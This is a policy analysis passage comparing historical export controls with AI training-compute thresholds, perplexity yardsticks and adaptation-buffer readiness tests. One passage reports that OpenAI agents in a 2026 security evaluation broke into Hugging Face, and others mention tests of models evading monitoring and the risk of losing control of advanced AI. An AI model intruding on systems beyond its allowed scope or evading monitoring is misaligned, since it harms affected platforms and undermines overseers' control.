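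Lewis counts the designs of military jet engine parts among the few successes of export control. Turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal with tiny cooling channels inside, which takes years of practice to master. China makes its own fighter engines now, but relied on Russian ones for decades.

These technologies differ in several ways from those in the table.

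| Feature | Uranium enrichment | Military jet engines | Technologies whose controls loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice | Essential | Essential | Buyers could use most of the products without it |
| Number of suppliers | A few large enrichment companies | A few leading manufacturers | Few for satellites and AI chips, many for encryption |
| Civilian market | Large for fuel, tiny for centrifuges | Large for airliner engines, small for military know-how | Usually large for the controlled product itself |
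| Agreement among suppliers | Strong since the 1970s | Partial, with Russia outside it | Weak after CoCom ended |

Buyers who lack tacit knowledge can do less with stolen goods or drawings. Libya bought centrifuge parts in large numbers but had not enriched a useful amount of uranium when it gave up its programme in 2003. An expert committee advising the Defense Department recognised the value of such knowledge in 1976, when it recommended controlling the ability to make products more tightly than the products themselves. Lind and Mastanduno point out that this approach had the drawback of broadening American controls, because the same know-how often serves both civilian and military industries. Officials still found the distinction useful in 2014, when they relaxed controls on much satellite hardware but not on expertise about launches and failures.

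Civilian demand matters mainly through its effect on how hard companies press governments to relax controls. Power companies can buy reactor fuel without owning centrifuges, and airlines can buy engines without knowing how to cast the blades. China's C919 airliner uses engines from a joint venture between General Electric and the French company Safran, so the manufacturers can earn money in China while keeping their methods secret. They have little reason to campaign against a control that protects those secrets.

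This is better evidence of industry's influence than the table alone. Companies lobbied against controls that the government later loosened, and had less reason to lobby against those on enrichment and jet engines, which lasted. The evidence is still only suggestive, because these two technologies also differ from the others in danger and difficulty.

None of these protections is permanent. People can carry tacit knowledge with them, as Khan did. Galeev and Sastry note that China has recruited specialists from leading Western and Taiwanese chip companies, which the Soviet Union could rarely do. Governments may also share know-how with friendly countries. In 2023 the United States cleared General Electric to transfer to India some of the methods for making a fighter engine.

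Two long-lasting controls cannot solve the selection problem, because choosing them for their survival biases the sample in the opposite direction. Researchers could design a better test by following every item on the control lists in a given year, such as 1990, until the government relaxed the control or the study ended. They could then compare similar items with and without foreign suppliers. Meijer, Lewis, and Lind and Mastanduno all rely on selected cases instead.

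### Whether relaxation did harm

The results of relaxing a control do not show whether the decision was sensible. Between 1999 and 2002, the government raised the computer limits on the basis of weak analysis, but this did not necessarily cause harm, because buyers could already do much of the same work with clusters. It prepared more carefully before improving civilian GPS, yet cheap satellite-guided weapons later became common.

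Lewis sometimes treats damage to American exporters as evidence that a control was useless. Lewis claims that the United States gave up markets "without affecting opponent capabilities", but later accepts that controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products less capable. A control can hurt exporters and slow a rival at the same time, so whether to keep it depends on the size of each effect.

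To measure the harm from relaxation, officials would need to know who obtained the technology, what they did with it, and what they would have done without it. Officials often did not know even who had obtained supercomputers, because many of the required inspections never took place.

The last question is the hardest to answer, even when the use is known. Soviet units that invaded Afghanistan in 1979 had trucks made with Western equipment at a factory near the Kama River, but the Soviet army could probably have found other trucks. The Nixon administration also let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. Lind and Mastanduno say these machines "likely" helped to improve the guidance of Soviet missiles, but they don't estimate how much.

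Officials measured the cost of controls to industry much more thoroughly than the harm that relaxation might have done. They surveyed lost satellite sales, for example, while the only studies of harm were a few investigations of particular incidents, and the agencies disagreed about the results. This imbalance favours relaxation in any debate that relies on numbers, because a company can report a lost contract within months, but a rival government will not report that an American computer improved its warheads.

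The estimate of the shrinking lead in microelectronics is one of the few attempts to put a number on a rival's gains. It depended on secret KGB documents. It covered a Soviet effort that relied heavily on theft and smuggling, so it is a poor guide to what the Soviet Union gained from sales that Western governments approved.

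## What the cases imply for AI compute thresholds

The chip thresholds in American export rules limit who may buy or rent AI hardware. Other AI rules apply to a model once its developer has used more than a set number of operations to train it. The older cases are relevant to both, but a training threshold can become outdated in a way the supercomputer limits did not. As methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so a few years later a model below the threshold can be as capable as an older one above it.

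### What current training thresholds require

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties from August 2025 | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model; the largest developers also publish a safety framework |
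| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Report training plans and safety test results to the federal government |

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so the United States has no general federal threshold for training. States have partly filled the gap. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review.

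A company with about 1,500 of Nvidia's H200 chips could pass the EU threshold in 100 days, if the chips ran 8-bit calculations at 40% of their top speed. Passing 10²⁶ operations in the same time would take about 15,000 chips.

These laws let a developer train a model of any size and sell it to anyone, as long as the developer carries out the required duties, so they are not access controls. The AI Diffusion Rule, since repealed, did use training compute to restrict access, through its control on model weights.

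A limit on sales can fail when buyers can get the same product abroad. Foreign supply doesn't defeat a duty to publish safety tests, because the purpose of that duty is to inform the public and the government. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own risk practices and requires them to disclose the evidence. The lessons about foreign competition therefore apply mainly to chip controls and to any future limit on releasing models, while the lessons about outdated thresholds apply to all of these rules.

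### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Suppose a threshold is set at k times the level most developers can reach, and that level doubles every d months. After t months the level has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d), so it reaches the threshold after d × log₂(k) months. If k is 8 and d is 15, the level has to double three times, which takes 45 months. Doubling k to 16 adds only another 15 months.

Two rates of change matter for AI. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found somewhat faster improvement but called its results broadly consistent with earlier work. Hardware improves more slowly, with the computation that a dollar buys doubling roughly every two and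 a half years.

| Trend | Doubling time | How long an eightfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 30 months | 90 months |
| Better training methods | 8 months | 24 months |
| Both together | about 6 months | about 19 months |

Cheaper computing makes a threshold too broad, because more developers can afford to pass it. The supercomputer limits became too broad in this way when they began to cover home computers. Better training methods make a threshold too narrow, because a model can be just as capable when trained with fewer operations. Training methods are improving much faster than computing is getting cheaper, so a fixed training threshold is more likely to miss dangerous models than to burden harmless ones.

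The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was 38 months old in December 2026. If the computation needed halved every 8 months, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would by then take about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU threshold. At the slow end of Epoch's range, it would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵.

Anthropic's disclosures support the same conclusion. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left this incident outside the rules, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

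In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, the user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold may therefore still cover the most powerful models while missing others that are nearly as powerful.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. A tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 3.3 halvings of the computation needed, or roughly 27 months of progress at one halving every 8 months. It would bring many current models under the rules, but legislators would soon have to reconsider the threshold.

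### Why a capability spreads while the leaders move ahead

Better training methods let small companies reach capabilities that were once too expensive for them, but small companies stay behind because rich ones benefit from the same methods. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and methods become eight times more efficient over two years. A company that can afford only 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations will then be able to reach it. A company that can already afford 10²⁶ will be able to get results that would take 8 × 10²⁶ today, and its budget will probably have grown as well.

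In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses this pattern to distinguish two kinds of policy. A "frontier target" concerns whichever models are the most advanced at the time, while a "fixed-capability target" concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. Governments can pursue a frontier target by watching a few companies with enormous data centres. For a fixed capability, they would have to watch more people every year because, in her view, something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

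Whether officials should raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on its purpose. They should raise it as training runs grow if it is meant to cover only the leading developers, but lower it as methods improve if it is meant to cover a fixed capability, in which case it will eventually cover thousands of developers. One threshold therefore cannot serve both purposes for long. The supercomputer rules had a similar conflict, because officials raised the limits to follow the market while the computers remained useful for the same weapons work.

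### Does computation still track capability?

A training threshold is useful only if models trained with more computation are generally more dangerous. Early in 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws on advanced AI largely assumed this, just as companies were turning to methods beyond pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Companies then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. They can also let the finished model reason at length before it answers, which uses more computation at run time.

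California's definition counts the operations a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not those the model uses at run time. Two models with the same training total can therefore differ considerably in capability, depending on how much computation they use at run time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began in 2024, around the same time as the rise of reasoning models.

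Another problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers. The small model gains some of the larger one's skill with much less computation. Under the EU's Act, the total should include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which covers part of this. New York's legislature at first passed a version of its bill that also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to make.

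*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes comparing models by a different yardstick, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a better model would score lower. Companies usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

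If a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, the model's perplexity score improves even though the number of operations does not change. A threshold based on perplexity would therefore not miss a model just because its developer had trained it efficiently, as a threshold based on operations could.

But the score doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Anthropic's chief science officer made this the main point of his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit.

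The best evidence in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) comes from OpenAI's models. It reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

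In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, scores on the index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If the most advanced closed models behave in the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. He also warned that developers might game the measure, since a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable.

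| Yardstick | Can developers know it before training? | Does it reflect better pretraining methods? | Does it reflect reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Yes, fairly exactly | No | Only the operations used |
| Perplexity | Roughly, from smaller models | Yes | No |
| Capability tests | No | Yes | Yes |

Kaplan's argument against using perplexity as the only limit is stronger than the case for it, and it applies even more to training operations. He proposes combining a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers can't use any of these to determine in advance whether the law will apply, but they can use the number of training operations. That number is therefore still useful for deciding which models officials should examine, though it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

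### Small units, suppliers and open-weight models

A training threshold avoids one weakness of the old supercomputer limits, which buyers evaded by linking many small machines. The threshold counts all the operations used to train a model, whether they ran on one large computer or a thousand small ones. The aggregate TPP limit of November 2026 applies the same idea to chips in linked data centres. But neither method measures what many copies of a finished model can do together. A customer who runs a thousand copies of a model just below the threshold may achieve more than someone running one copy of a model just above it.

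The total is also hard for outsiders to check. Buyers could read a supercomputer's rating in a catalogue, but most AI companies keep their training figures secret. Some proposals for international agreements would solve this by monitoring every data centre large enough to train an advanced model. If such models need less computation than people thought, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests, a secret project could use a smaller data centre, which would be harder to find.

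Hardware is easier to control because there are so few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Toner agreed that people who argue "if we don't sell, China will" overlook China's inability to make enough chips. A strict control on large numbers of advanced chips is therefore more practical than the control on small multiprocessor computers was around 2000, when buyers could assemble the same machines from parts.

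The advantage applies only to large projects. Toner thinks chip controls could limit how many groups can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but could not stop someone from running eight in a basement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because every weapon depends on enriched uranium, and that even these controls required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Training an advanced model still requires scarce chips, but a trained model can be copied without them.

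Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and no government can recall the copies. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the world has somewhat more warning than these estimates before open-weight models catch up.

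These gaps are short compared with the earlier cases. The military had about five years between the 1995 proposal to jam GPS regionally and the end of the deliberate errors. A restriction on American model weights might lose most of its effect within months, because a Chinese developer could publish a comparable model. Chips are different because a rival has to manufacture each one.

### Four ways to update a threshold

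| Design | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | Annual reviews of computer limits | Officials can delay or skip the analysis |
| Automatic indexing | None on this scale; officials raised computer limits by hand | A small error in the assumed rate grows every year |
| Foreign availability test | The 2020 tier rule for satellite images | It considers rivals' products, not the harm they could do |
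| Defensive readiness test | The GPS law of 1996 | Readiness is difficult to measure |

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the law's definitions (California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The law directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify (California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The first two aims favour a count of operations over a capability test, but outsiders cannot easily verify the count.

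The department can only advise the legislature. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general change the definitions directly. The EU gave the European Commission that power, so the Commission can act without a new law. Speed matters because, at the 8-month halving rate, the computation needed for a given capability falls by almost two-thirds in a year.

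California may also do more than adjust its thresholds. In November 2026, the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Lowering the threshold automatically would avoid waiting for a legislature. If the aim were to follow a fixed capability, the law could halve the threshold every 8 months. But the rate at which the compute needed for that capability falls is uncertain. Over three years, halving every 5 months would cut the threshold by a factor of about 150, while halving every 14 months would cut it by a factor of 6. A falling threshold would also soon cover small developers. A training run of 4 × 10²⁴ operations needs about 600 H200s for 100 days, or about $4 million at $3 per chip per hour. A revenue test like California's would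 spare small companies the heaviest duties, although a small company can still build a dangerous model.

A compute threshold that rose with the largest models would lower compliance costs, but it would repeat the mistake made with the computer limits of 1999 to 2002. Officials would exempt models because companies had built bigger ones, without assessing what the exempted models could do.

A foreign availability test suits controls on access better than it suits duties. For model weights, officials would check whether a comparable model is already available from abroad. One published model is enough to meet any test of quantity, because it can be copied without limit. Officials should still compare the specific abilities that worry them instead of an overall score, since the gap in cybersecurity appears to be about twice the gap in general ability. For chips, officials would have to count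 how many a foreign factory can actually deliver, which the government did not publicly do before it approved H200 sales.

The test also requires agreement on what the control is for. Toner told the interviewer Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity" about the goal of the chip controls. A slower Chinese chip may not count as comparable if the goal is to keep China from training the most advanced models, but it may if the goal is to keep a chip out of a weapons laboratory.

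### Adaptation buffers and what readiness means

Toner proposes using the time before dangerous AI capabilities spread to prepare for them. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first model with a capability and the wide availability of similar models. During this period, people already know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting the capability earlier or by delaying wide access for a limited time. Toner supports some delay but opposes indefinite attempts to stop such models from spreading, because she thinks the necessary surveillance would be invasive and would fail anyway.

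This approach would plan for defensive maturity. A government would use a control to gain time for specific improvements in protection, rather than wait for protection to improve and then relax the control. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a similar approach, defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given spread of a given capability. A readiness test should therefore hold the model and its availability constant and measure whether attackers now do less damage.

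Toner's examples include stronger security at power and water companies, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiles of protective equipment. A test based on these examples could include the following questions.

| Question | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the model help? | Compare how often novices break into realistic test networks with and without it | Compare how well novices complete harmless laboratory tasks with and without it |
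| Are the defences in use? | Count the utilities and hospitals that have installed the fixes | Find the share of DNA orders that suppliers screen |
| How quickly can people recover? | Time the restoration of service after a simulated attack | Time the detection of an outbreak and the delivery of equipment |

The second row is the easiest to neglect. Officials relaxed the controls on GPS and encryption before the new protections were fully in use. Even a security tool that works in a laboratory does not protect a hospital until the hospital installs it.

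The test should also compare the time defenders need with the length of the buffer. Suppose open-weight models will match a new hacking ability in six months. If developers need one month to recognise the ability, software companies then need three to write fixes, and utilities need another nine to install them, the defences will be ready after 13 months, seven months too late. Officials could then speed up installation, which takes the longest, or look for a way to delay wide release. They should repeat the test with stronger models, because a defence that stops today's model may fail against the next one.

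OpenAI's proposal for limits on perplexity includes another kind of readiness test, in which companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has instead proposed that companies wait a fixed number of days before using their most advanced new models for AI research. A fixed delay is easier to verify, but like the time limits on satellite images, it can end before anyone has prepared.

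Both proposals concern the most advanced models and the danger that people could lose control of them. Toner thinks adaptation buffers would work less well against that danger, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. She also doubts that the buffers would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

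The people who run a readiness test should not benefit from a particular result. A developer has an interest in finding that defences are ready, while a security agency may prefer to find that they never are. To keep an agency from extending restrictions indefinitely, an AI rule could make them expire by default, as the 2020 rule on satellite images did. Independent testers could publish their results before each deadline.

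Even a well-run test would give the government limited control over foreign models. If American defences failed the test, the government could keep an American model restricted, but it could not stop a foreign developer from publishing an equivalent. Extending the restriction would then protect very little, and the result would be useful mainly for showing which defences urgently needed strengthening.
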